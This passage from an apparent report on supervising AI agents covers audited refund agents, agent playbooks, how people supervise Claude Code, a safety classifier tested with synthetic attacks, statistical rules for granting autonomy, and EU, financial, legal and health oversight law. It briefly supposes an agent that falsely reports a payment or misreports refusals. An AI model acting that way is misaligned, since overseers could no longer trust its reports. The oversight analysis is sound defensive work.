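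Some corrections revealed knowledge the auditors had never put into words. In a round of tuning before the 22 days, a rule that rejected any appeal with a shared-liability code lowered accuracy on a small batch of cases from 90 to 70 per cent. The company's software shows the current code, not the original, so an auditor might have entered the shared-liability code minutes earlier while granting the appeal.

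The system got 79.6 per cent of decisions right, compared with 72.7 per cent for an earlier one that relied on a language model alone, but the team had used those test cases to write the rules. On 1,462 cases collected before the 22 days began, accuracy rose from 77.0 per cent for an earlier version to 77.3 per cent for the last one, or about four more correct decisions. Approving every appeal would have scored 76.6 per cent. The auditors also saw the system's answer before giving their own, which may have pulled their decisions towards it and inflated all the scores. Zha and colleagues call this their most important caveat.

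The study more strongly supports testing every change. One practitioner replaced the 62 rules with a simple decision tree without rerunning past cases. Average accuracy across five models was 78.9 per cent with the refined rules, 66.8 per cent with the tree and 70.3 per cent with no rules. Zha and colleagues suggest that confident decisions could eventually skip human review, but the system's confidence score would be a poor guide to which ones. In one set of 139 cases, 95 decisions had high confidence scores, and 23 of those were wrong.

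*Auto-RecSys* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports clearer progress at Meta, where agents run experiments on the models that choose what to recommend to users. After each experiment, the agents record what went wrong and what fixed it in a file called a playbook. The researchers followed 31 experiments on one model and counted the steps agents spent recovering from operational failures, such as a job that failed on unsuitable hardware.

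| Experiments | Recovery steps per experiment |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 4.0 |
| 5 to 20 | 1.3 |
| 21 to 25, after a change to the underlying model | All five needed recovery |
| 26 to 31 | 0.5 |

This is fairly good evidence that a written record stops an agent from repeating operational mistakes. But a failed job is easy to notice, unlike many wrong refunds. The count also left out debugging while the agents programmed a new idea, and nobody ran the same experiments without the playbook, so part of the fall may have another cause. The relapse at experiment 21 matters as much as the improvement. The new setup needed different hardware and software versions, and six changes in a row that had improved the old model failed to improve the new one.

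### Lessons that go stale

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, logged 118 failures by agents that edited the author's own notes and scripts over about six weeks. The largest group was outdated documentation, with 48 cases, although 35 of those were found in one day of auditing. The agents' instructions grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in 18 days. The author then cut them to 11,877 words, but they grew by 27 per cent in the next three weeks.

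Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recreated five of the failures with and without their fixes to see which fixes still had an effect. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed four of the tasks, and in three of them the old failure didn't occur even without the fix. In the fourth, it left wrong counts in the documentation in all three runs without an automatic check, but in neither of the two runs it completed with the check. A written rule didn't help the older Sonnet 4.5, which badly overestimated how long a job would take in two out of three runs both with and without the rule.

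These results come from three runs per condition on one person's files, so they can't show that the old failures have gone for good. Only one test both removed a written rule and reached the situation the rule was for. The method is still worth copying, because 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model version made each rule necessary and setting a date to retest the rule.

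An old rule can also do harm after an upgrade to a stronger model. When Zha and colleagues gave their first, unrefined rules to Kimi K2.5, its accuracy on 139 cases rose from 50.4 to 73.2 per cent. The same rules lowered the accuracy of the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 from 82.7 to 74.1 per cent, apparently because it followed them where it would have done better without them.

The number of times a failure recurs is a poor measure of how well the rule against it works. *From Software Factory to Solution Factory* (2026) shows that if a failure would occur λ times a week and a rule catches a share d of them, (1 − d) × λ still get through. If the agent makes a mistake ten times a week, a rule that catches 80 per cent of them lets two through. A useless rule against a mistake that happens once a week lets only one through, so it looks better. Before dropping a rule, the retailer should compare how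 often the failure gets through with and without the rule.

### Operators who learn to supervise

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people supervise its programming agent, Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

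These figures show that people changed how they supervised, but not that the agent's work became more reliable, because the study didn't measure how many errors users missed. An interruption doesn't necessarily mean that the user caught a mistake. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in about 32 per cent of interruptions, while 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow or doing too much, and 7 per cent because the user already had enough help. Experienced users may have attempted harder tasks. New users began with manual approval switched on, so some of the change may only be people adjusting that setting. People who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it before their 750th session.

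Anthropic also sees a sign that agents could do more alone than people allow. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the employees' interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Anthropic released new models during that period, and Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, so the figures don't show how much of the change came from better supervision and how much from a better agent. Anthropic accepts that the shift may be slower outside software, where checking a result can take as much expertise as producing it.

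There is stronger evidence that an operator's knowledge of the subject helps. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions, in which Claude rated how well each user understood the task. Success was backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, in 15 per cent of novices' sessions and 28 to 33 per cent of sessions by users of intermediate skill and above. When sessions ran into trouble, the rate was 4 per cent for novices and 15 per cent for experts. The comparison adjusts for the type and value of the work, but Claude judged both expertise and outcome from the same transcript, and Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone used the results.

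For the retailer, this supports choosing reviewers who know refunds well. It doesn't show that reviewers improve with months of practice, and some pay less attention over time. A reviewer's confidence is also not a reliable sign of how well they catch errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. To find out whether its reviewers are improving, the retailer can compare the share of planted errors they catch in their first month with the share they catch in their sixth.

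### What the provider learns from other customers

A provider can see patterns that no single customer could. For example, Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved 97 per cent of permission requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company replaced most of these requests on several of its plans with software that blocks risky actions. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people rejected a clearly dangerous command 13.6 per cent of the time, while the software blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, then supplied synthetic attacks, and Anthropic's fixes cut the share the software missed from 12 to 7 per cent.

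Customers benefit from such work without suffering the accidents themselves. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no live systems of their own at risk, so employees who do might be more careful. The software checks for destructive actions and leaks, so it wouldn't detect a refund agent paying for two lamps when only one was broken.

Providers may also have limited information about their customers' agents. Anthropic writes in its February study that it can't reliably link a customer's separate requests into one agent's session, or see checks that people make later in the customer's own systems. A provider with a thousand retailers as customers might still not know how often its agent issues incorrect refunds.

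Some lessons carry over to related work. Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, had an agent study its own failures and store each lesson as a small addition to the model. Three lessons from operations tasks raised success on workflow tasks from 75.0 to 87.5 per cent. On a wider set of office tasks, the share that the agent completed in all three runs rose from 51.6 to 64.6 per cent. Part of the benefit may come from extra attempts, since the system retried tasks it had failed. On a separate set of research tasks, the method added 17.0 points, but three attempts without lessons added 10.9. When a lesson didn't fit the task, the agent performed worse than it did with no lesson.

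At Meta, only the headings of a mature playbook were useful for the next model. *From Software Factory to Solution Factory* describes a system in which agents can propose lessons, but only a person can add them to the template for the next project. The retailer should likewise treat a provider's lessons from other shops as suggestions to test on its own refunds. It should give even less weight to results from a different kind of work, since agents that behave well in one department may not in another.

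Before taking the provider's experience into account, the retailer should ask how many customers use the same version for refunds, who checks the results and what errors they have found. If the provider can't answer, its experience is no reason to reduce review.

### How much a run without failures proves

The head of customer service can get a firmer answer by counting checked cases. If an agent fails in a share p of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. If no failures are seen, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent. For large n, the limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 cases without a failure, it is about 1 per cent, because an agent that failed 1 per cent of the time would have only about a 5 per cent chance of getting all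 300 right (0.99³⁰⁰).

| Failure rate the firm wants to rule out | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 95 |
| 2% | 150 | 237 |
| 1% | 300 | 474 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,740 |

Medical researchers use the same "rule of three" when no patient in a trial has suffered a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that such a result doesn't prove a drug safe, and advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The retailer should ask similar questions about its agent.

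Undetected errors are the biggest problem. If reviewers notice only a share c of the errors, finding none in n cases supports an upper limit of 3/(n × c) on the error rate. With 300 cases and reviewers who catch 70 per cent of errors, the limit is 1.4 per cent. If the 70 per cent comes from only 50 planted errors, the true share could be as low as 56 per cent, which would raise the limit to 1.8 per cent. Real errors may also be harder to spot than planted ones. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a live agent system whose 4,286 tests and 827 other checks passed during most of its hidden failures. The best detector was a person using the product as a customer would. At the retailer, a support worker could follow a few refunds each week from the customer's first message until the money arrives.

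The calculation also fails if the cases share a cause or if their mix changes. Three hundred refunds for the same faulty lamp are closer to one case than to 300. An October without errors is weak evidence about January, when people return gifts without a receipt. The limit for a rare kind of case is much higher than the overall limit. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule applies to subgroups of patients, and it works the same way for refunds. If only 30 of the 300 were partial returns, the limit for partial returns is about 10 per cent.

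A firm can also fool itself by waiting for a good run before it reduces review. An agent that gets 1 per cent of cases wrong will take, on average, only about 1,900 cases to get 300 right in a row. The head of customer service should therefore decide in advance which cases will count towards the decision.

A new model version resets n to zero, because the earlier cases show only what the old version did. A new tool or skill file can also reset n to zero for the cases it affects.

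### A rule for widening and withdrawing autonomy

The retailer can turn these limits into a rule. The figures below are illustrative and assume reviewers catch 70 per cent of errors. Each week, support workers decide a random sample of refund requests of up to £60 before they see the agent's answer, which avoids the main weakness of the Chinese study.

| Stage | What the agent may do with refunds up to £60 | Weekly blind checks | When to move on |
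|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prepare payments, which a person approves | 85 | At most one error in 340 checks over four weeks |
| 2 | Pay alone | 85 | At most one error in 680 checks over eight weeks |
| 3 | Pay alone | 50 | Never; the checks continue |

Passing the first stage is evidence that the agent's error rate is below 2 per cent, the rate the retailer assumed when it set the £60 limit. Passing the second is evidence that the rate is below 1 per cent. At four minutes each, approving all 450 small refunds takes 30 hours a week, while 85 blind checks take less than six hours and 50 take a little over three. The rule is deliberately cautious. An agent that gets 2 per cent of refunds wrong would pass the first stage only about one time in 20, but one that gets 0.5 per cent wrong would still fail it about a third of the time. After a failed attempt, the retailer should find and fix the cause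 before starting a new count, because repeated attempts give a bad agent more chances to pass by luck.

The agent must also have stopped making the mistakes recorded in its log. *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (2026) recommends closing a failure only after at least three consecutive clean rounds of retesting. If each round is a single run, an agent that still makes the mistake half the time has a one in eight chance of passing, so serious failures need more rounds.

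Withdrawing autonomy should take less evidence than granting it.

| What happens | What the retailer does |
|---|---|
| The agent pays the wrong account, reveals another customer's details or reports a payment it didn't make | Stops all refunds, investigates and restarts at stage 1 |
| Blind checks find two errors in one week | Returns to stage 1 until someone finds the cause |
| Reviewers catch fewer than 25 of 50 planted errors | Stops widening, halves the daily cap on refunds and improves the reviews |
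| Blind checks fall more than a week behind | Slows the agent or adds reviewers |
| A new kind of request appears | Starts that kind at stage 1 with its own count |

With 85 checks a week, an agent that gets 0.5 per cent wrong would trigger the two-error rule by chance about once every six months. If its error rate rose to 2 per cent, it would take about three weeks on average to trigger the rule. By then the agent would have made around 27 wrong payments, worth £540 at an average of £20. The retailer can afford that on small refunds, but an insurer couldn't accept the same delay on large claims.

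When reviewers are missing errors, the rule lowers the cap instead of returning to prior approval, which wouldn't help much. A firm also needs more review when its reviewers are weak. When Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers were right 80 per cent of the time instead of 90, the average share of cases that people had to review rose by 23 percentage points. When reviewers are overloaded, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends slowing the work, pausing less important agents or adding staff.

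Refunds between £60 and £120 would need their own count, and checking 340 of them at 25 a week would take nearly 14 weeks. Refusals and payments to a different card should keep their existing rules however long the agent goes without an error, because the count doesn't measure how much harm each error does.

### What to retest after a model upgrade

Before a new model version handles live requests, the retailer should run it and the current version on 200 past cases that nobody has used for tuning, and have a support worker read every case where they differ. It should also retry the forbidden actions from its release tests, such as a payment to a different card, and check that the agent reports each refusal truthfully. If the retailer uses the agent's confidence to choose cases for review, it has to retest that method too.

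The engineer should then replay each past failure at least three times with its rule and three times without it. If the failure returns only without the rule, the rule should stay. If a case goes wrong only with the rule, the rule may be making the new model perform worse. If the failure doesn't return at all, the owner of the skill file can consider removing the rule, but three clean runs are weak evidence because they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63 per cent. Automatic checks against expensive mistakes should stay whatever the result.

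The new version then needs its own record. If the provider releases a new version every three months and each one starts again at stage 1, the agent will hardly ever reach stage 3. The retailer can save time by running the old and new versions side by side for four weeks. Both decide the same 85 blind-checked refunds a week, but only the old version can issue payments. If the new version makes at most one error in the 340 refunds, it can take over at stage 2 without the support workers doing any extra blind checks. It will not yet have made a real payment, so someone should watch its first day of live refunds.

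## Oversight duties in general AI law, finance and legal services

The retailer can set its own rule for reducing review because few laws govern how it checks a £20 refund. A bank that refuses someone a loan and a solicitor who files a claim in court have less freedom. Laws and regulators influence who must be able to stop their AI agents, who answers for mistakes and which records they keep.

### Which uses the EU AI Act treats as high-risk

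The EU's AI Act is the broadest of these laws, but its main oversight duties cover only systems it classes as high-risk. A system can fall into that class because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a lift or a medical device, or because it serves a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act. Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections.

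The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* sets out the list's four entries for essential services: deciding who gets public benefits, assessing people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and sorting emergency calls. The entry on credit excludes fraud detection. The burst-pipe agent falls outside the list because it settles household claims rather than pricing life or health insurance. The refund agent is also outside the list, but an agent that screens job applicants is on it. Because a system's class depends mainly on its purpose, an agent with a lot of freedom may not be subject to the duties that apply to a simple scoring tool.

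A system on the list can avoid the high-risk class if it does only narrow or preparatory work and doesn't profile people. A bank might claim this exemption for an agent that gathers documents for a credit officer, but the agent loses it if it also evaluates the applicant's finances, because that is profiling. According to the law firm William Fry, the Commission's draft guidance treats a system that assesses creditworthiness as high-risk whatever else it does.

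That guidance is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. A firm can use the guidelines to support its reasoning but can't rely on them completely, because they aren't binding and the Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

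### What the provider builds and what the deployer does

Article 14 mostly requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the law as amended in July 2026, lists five things that the system must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

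1. Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults.
2. Stay aware of automation bias.
3. Interpret its output correctly.
4. Decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output.
5. Intervene, or stop it in a safe state.

A confirmation prompt with two buttons would meet few of the requirements on this list. For a hiring agent, the provider might also have to show which parts of an application led to a low ranking, explain which kinds of career the agent tends to misjudge, and let a recruiter restore a rejected applicant. Explaining the agent's likely misjudgements is the weakest of these measures, since the Joint Research Centre's experiment found that professionals followed a discriminatory AI even after a warning.

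Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This is the article's central duty, as stated on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The Act doesn't define support or set a maximum caseload. A sensible reading of "support" would include enough time to examine a case, because an overseer who has 43 seconds per decision can't use their competence, training or authority.

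The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and make sure any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. It must keep any system logs it controls for at least six months. It must tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes or helps make a decision about them, and tell employees before it uses a high-risk system at their workplace.

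Banks and other financial institutions meet the Act's general monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in EU financial services law, and they keep the logs with their other regulatory records. They still have to appoint competent overseers.

### The dates after the 2026 amendments

Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed that date with an amending law that took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new dates.

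| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Support for staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025; softened in July 2026 |
| Transparency, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Under the amendment, if a company puts a high-risk system into service before the relevant date, the Act's high-risk duties apply only once the system's design changes significantly. Public authorities must bring their existing systems into line by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. A private lender could therefore launch an agent in November 2027 and, in theory, avoid the duties for years. But agents change often, and a provider that replaces the model, adds tools and lets the agent approve loans that it used to recommend would find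 it hard to deny that the design had changed.

Parliament and the Council also softened the duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. Overseers of high-risk systems will still need competence and training under Article 26.

### Who answers for an agent in finance

Financial regulators had rules on supervision and records long before AI agents appeared, and they have mostly applied those rules to agents. IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, published a toolkit in May 2026 for authorities that supervise firms' use of AI, including agents. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) lists the toolkit's four areas as governance and risk management, outside suppliers, disclosure, and record-keeping.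 The toolkit isn't binding, but it includes questions for supervisors to ask, which firms can use to prepare for an inspection.

IOSCO's AI supervisory toolkit distinguishes four levels of human oversight, according to *What IOSCO’s new AI supervisory toolkit means for regulated trading firms*, by the software vendor ipushpull. They run from "human-in-control" through "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop" to "human-out-of-the-loop". In common industry usage, a human in the loop approves actions beforehand and a human on the loop monitors them live. A firm should record which of an agent's actions fall under each level, because a single label for the whole agent would hide the difference between drafting a research note and placing a trade.

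Under Britain's senior managers regime, a financial firm tells the regulator which senior person is responsible for each main area of its business. The regulator can fine or ban a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) told Reuters that it would use this regime, along with its consumer duty, to hold bosses responsible for what agents do (*Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, 2025). It is less clear which steps are reasonable when an agent has made thousands of decisions that the manager never saw. A committee of MPs asked the FCA for guidance by the end of 2026 on how well senior managers should understand the AI they are responsible for (BusinessWorld, *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say*).

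The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), published in July, recommends monitoring the move to autonomous systems and adapting the rules to it. The law firm A&O Shearman expects the senior managers regime to stay as it is, with clarification on autonomous AI, and expects examples of good and poor practice later in the year (*Report issued by the Mills Review*, 2026).

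Under the Bank of England's principles on model risk, SS1/23, a senior manager takes overall responsibility for a bank's models, and people independent of a model's developers validate it. In guidance from 2011 called SR 11-7, American banking regulators similarly asked for validation by people with no stake in the model. They replaced it in April 2026 with a version that excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is changing so fast. The new guidance therefore still covers a bank's conventional credit-scoring model, but not the agent that collects the documents and acts on the score. The bank remains responsible for managing the agent's risks, and until regulators issue more specific guidance, it would do well to have independent staff test the model and the agent together.

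American brokers have more detailed advice on records from their regulator, FINRA, which published its 2026 oversight report in December 2025. Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) summarises the report's suggestions, which include logging prompts and outputs, recording which model version the firm used and when, and having people check regularly for errors and bias. An investigator needs the version number because the same prompt may produce a different answer months later. Plyler's *FINRA highlights trends and risks in member firms use of GenAI* (2025) points out that some outputs also count as communications with customers, which a firm must review and keep.

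FINRA warns of AI agents that act without a person's approval, exceed their authority, mishandle sensitive data or are hard to audit, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda*. FINRA's report suggests points for firms to consider but doesn't create new rules. DLA Piper (2025) concludes that FINRA expects some human oversight, adapted quality testing or both, so a broker can argue for letting an agent take some actions without a person's approval.

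| Setting | Who answers | Who checks the system | Main records |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk use in the EU | The provider and deployer as organisations; the deployer assigns overseers | The provider before sale; the deployer in use | Logs for at least six months |
| British bank | A senior manager whose name the regulator holds | Staff independent of the developers | List of models, validation reports |
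| American broker | The firm and its registered supervisors | The firm, by testing and continued review | Prompts, outputs, model versions, customer communications |

### Why a lawyer answers for the work

Regulation of legal services starts from the individual professional. In England and Wales, only authorised people and firms may carry out certain work, including conducting a court case for someone else. A solicitor owes duties to the court as well as to the client, carries insurance and can lose the right to practise. A court can't strike off an AI agent, and the agent has no money to compensate a client. The solicitors' code of conduct also makes supervisors accountable for legal work that others do on their behalf. It would be odd if delegating to software carried less responsibility than delegating to a trainee.

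In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association said that lawyers may use generative AI but must check its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool on routine contracts might reasonably check fewer of its contract summaries, but should still check every case it cites in a court filing.

In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court found that 21 of the 23 quotations from earlier cases in a lawyer's opening brief were invented. The lawyer had written a draft, used ChatGPT to improve it, and run the result through other AI tools to look for errors, but hadn't read the final version before filing it. The court fined the lawyer $10,000 and said that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file. The extra AI tools looked like a second check, but looking up the cases would have exposed the invented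 quotations in minutes.

The High Court in London dealt with a related failure the same year in *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), a judgment on two cases. In one, a solicitor had relied on research the client had done with AI, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited didn't exist. The court referred the solicitor to the regulator. It also warned the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers that in future cases it would ask what they had done to prevent such filings, so responsibility extends beyond the person who signs the document.

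Neither judgment prevents a firm from building its service around AI. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm it had approved to provide legal services through AI. The firm helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court, from the first reminder letter to the trial documents.

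The regulator based its approval on several controls. Garfield's system doesn't propose case law, the kind of output that went wrong in California and London. It needs the client's approval before taking any step. Named solicitors remain accountable for everything it produces, and the firm must carry the same insurance as any other. Philip Young, the solicitor who co-founded the firm, said at launch that he would check every output at first and later check only a sample.

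The client's approval and the solicitor's check catch different mistakes. A plumber who is owed £900 can confirm the amount and the customer's name, but probably can't tell whether the system has calculated the interest correctly or overlooked a defence. Once the solicitor reads only a sample, some letters go out that no one qualified has seen. That may be acceptable for a reminder, which the firm can withdraw, but less so for a claim form, which starts a court case. A sample is also likely to miss rare faults.

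The arrangement is still good evidence that an English regulator will not insist on a solicitor reading every document, provided the task is narrow and a solicitor is accountable for the results. It provides little evidence about advice on a divorce or a criminal charge, where the facts vary far more and a client may not be able to undo the harm caused by a mistake.

### Review of each decision, or limits and monitoring

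Lawyers and financial firms are diverging on how much a person must review. Courts expect a lawyer to verify each citation, while financial firms increasingly doubt that anyone can check each action an agent takes. The Bank of England has begun to agree with the firms.

In late 2025, the Bank of England held three meetings with banks and insurers. According to its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants thought that the usual way of validating a model, by working out how its inputs lead to its outputs, wouldn't last as agents spread. They wanted more testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do. Most participants saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. These firms have a financial interest in less review, but they also know how many decisions their systems make.

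A consortium of industry and academic experts that advises the Bank of England and the FCA raised the same problem. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record that some members expected human review to come under more strain as agents move from back offices into markets. One thought that errors might become so hard to spot that firms would need to monitor the parts of a system in real time instead of its output. In June, members again noted that human review isn't practical everywhere, and suggested using simulations to rehearse bad outcomes. The June *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) also discuss "execution boundaries", which separate the model's reasoning from the ordinary software that carries out an action. The payment limits on the refund agent are one example.

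Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, went further that month in a speech, *Agents of change*. She said that firms probably can't have a person check everything an agent does, and that they might need more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability (Breeden, 2026). Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, read the speech as a possible change of approach, since the Bank had said for years that its existing framework was enough. Breeden was talking mainly about payments and trading, where an agent may act many times before a person has read one request.

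The strongest argument for reviewing each decision is that it protects the person affected. If a bank wrongly refuses a loan, a low overall error rate does not help the applicant. An officer who reads the file can notice that a drop in income was due to parental leave and correct the decision before it does any harm, whereas monitoring may reveal the pattern months later. Someone who has to sign a decision also has a reason to understand it. In some fields, checking takes little effort compared with the harm it can prevent, such as when a lawyer looks up a case.

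Those who favour limits and monitoring reply that review on this scale is often nominal. Reviewers miss errors when they have too many cases, and their signatures then give false assurance. Reading single files also misses small biases, and the consortium pointed out that errors spreading slowly through several firms might show only when someone compares them. A limit on a trading agent's total position takes effect before a person could read the first order.

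A firm can monitor only the outcomes it thought to measure, and it may never learn that a loan applicant it refused would have repaid. Some consortium members worried that using a kill switch to stop a faulty agent could also block payments across the financial system.

The AI Act allows both individual review and the use of limits and monitoring, because it ties oversight to risk and autonomy and requires people who can override the system, but does not prescribe when they must check it. A firm can therefore choose an approach for each type of decision, and lending involves decisions suited to each. Individual review makes most sense where a mistake would seriously affect one person and a reviewer could realistically spot it, while limits and monitoring make more sense where actions are fast, small or only meaningful in bulk.

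### A lending agent

Suppose a bank in an EU country wants an agent to handle applications for personal loans of up to €20,000. The agent reads payslips and bank statements, fetches a credit score, works out what the applicant can afford, and recommends approving or refusing the loan. The bank receives 2,000 applications a month. The figures in this example are illustrative.

The agent is high-risk because it assesses the creditworthiness of individuals. An agent that only looked for forged payslips would probably fall under the exception for fraud detection, and one that assessed loans to limited companies wouldn't be judging a person's credit.

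The bank next has to establish whether it is only a deployer. If it buys a finished lending agent, the software company is the provider. But if the bank turns a general office agent into a lending agent, it becomes the provider and takes on the duties of design, documentation and assessment as well. The July amendment requires the original supplier to hand over documentation and information about known limitations, unless it had clearly specified that its product was not to become a high-risk system. The bank's risk officer should check for such an exclusion before the engineers start work.

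Some duties already apply, regardless of the AI Act's timetable. EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. The rule therefore still applies to a bank whose credit officer approves every proposal without reading it. Newer EU consumer credit rules, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, also give applicants a right to an explanation and a review by a person when the lender used automated processing to assess them.

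| Duty | Person at the bank | Applies |
|---|---|---|
| Explain an assessment and have a person review it on request | Credit officer who didn't handle the application | Now |
| Help staff to understand the AI they use | Head of lending | Now |
| Assess the effect on applicants' fundamental rights before first use | Risk officer | From 2 December 2027 |
| Assign overseers with competence, training, authority and support | Head of lending | From 2 December 2027 |
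| Tell applicants that the bank uses a high-risk AI system | Head of lending | From 2 December 2027 |
| Keep the logs | Engineer, with the risk officer | From 2 December 2027 |
| Suspend the agent and report a serious risk | Overseer, then risk officer | From 2 December 2027 |

If the bank launches in 2027 before that date, it could postpone the later duties until the design changes significantly. But it would gain little, because it would then have to add logs, controls and training to a system already in daily use.

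The head of lending now has to decide which applications the overseers will review. At ten minutes each, reviewing all 2,000 would take 333 hours a month, more than two full-time jobs. Suppose the agent proposes to refuse 660. Credit officers could review every refusal in 110 hours and a random 120 of the approvals in another 20, slightly less than one full-time job in total. Refusals get more attention because a mistaken refusal harms the applicant and the bank would otherwise not find out. Approvals need some attention because a loan that someone can't afford to repay also does harm, and the first missed payments may be months away.

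If 5 per cent of the proposed refusals are wrong and the officers catch 70 per cent of the wrong ones, they will correct 23 of the 33 mistakes. The other 10 applicants will depend on their right to ask for a review. The refusal letter should explain that right clearly, and a different officer should carry out the review, since the first has already agreed with the agent.

The bank also has to compare refusal rates between groups of applicants. Suppose 1,000 of the applicants come from each of two groups, and the agent proposes to refuse 30 per cent of one group and 36 per cent of the other. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 200 times. Yet an officer reading the files would see only 60 extra refusals among 360, each with a plausible reason. The gap doesn't prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in income or debt, but the bank should investigate before it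 lets the agent continue. If the groups differ by ethnicity, the bank may not hold the data it needs to compare them. The July amendment allows deployers of high-risk systems to use such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and with safeguards, including deleting it afterwards.

For each application, the bank should record the documents the agent read, its proposal, the model version, the officer's decision and the reason for any change. The law requires the bank to keep the agent's logs for at least six months, but that is too short. If a borrower stops paying after 14 months, the bank will need the original record to find out whether the agent misread a payslip or the borrower lost a job.

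As with refunds, the overseer should be able to stop part of the agent's work. For example, if the agent starts misreading one employer's payslips, the overseer could send the affected applications to credit officers. If the fault is wider, the overseer should halt all new decisions but let the bank pay out loans it has already agreed, because those customers may have signed a contract for a car or a new roof.

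## Oversight in health care and medicines manufacture

Who needs to oversee a clinical system depends mainly on how directly it affects treatment, because a patient who takes the wrong medicine for three months may suffer irreversible harm. By contrast, if a bank's agent wrongly refuses a loan, an officer can reopen the file.

| What the system does | Clinician who must be there | Who normally answers for an error |
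|---|---|---|
| Prepares paperwork | Someone who can check it against the patient or the record before it goes out | The person who signs it, and the employer |
| Advises a clinician | A clinician qualified to make the decision without the system | That clinician and the employer; the maker too if the product is defective |
| Acts on treatment | A doctor who takes referred cases, and one who answers for the rules | Largely unsettled |

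Courts generally judge clinicians by what a competent colleague would have done, so a doctor who signs a bad recommendation can't usually blame the software. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health law professor Michelle Mello explains that American courts haven't settled the software maker's liability, mostly because few such claims have reached them. In the EU, new product liability rules cover products sold after 9 December 2026 and expressly count software as a product, which should make it easier for an injured patient to claim against the maker.

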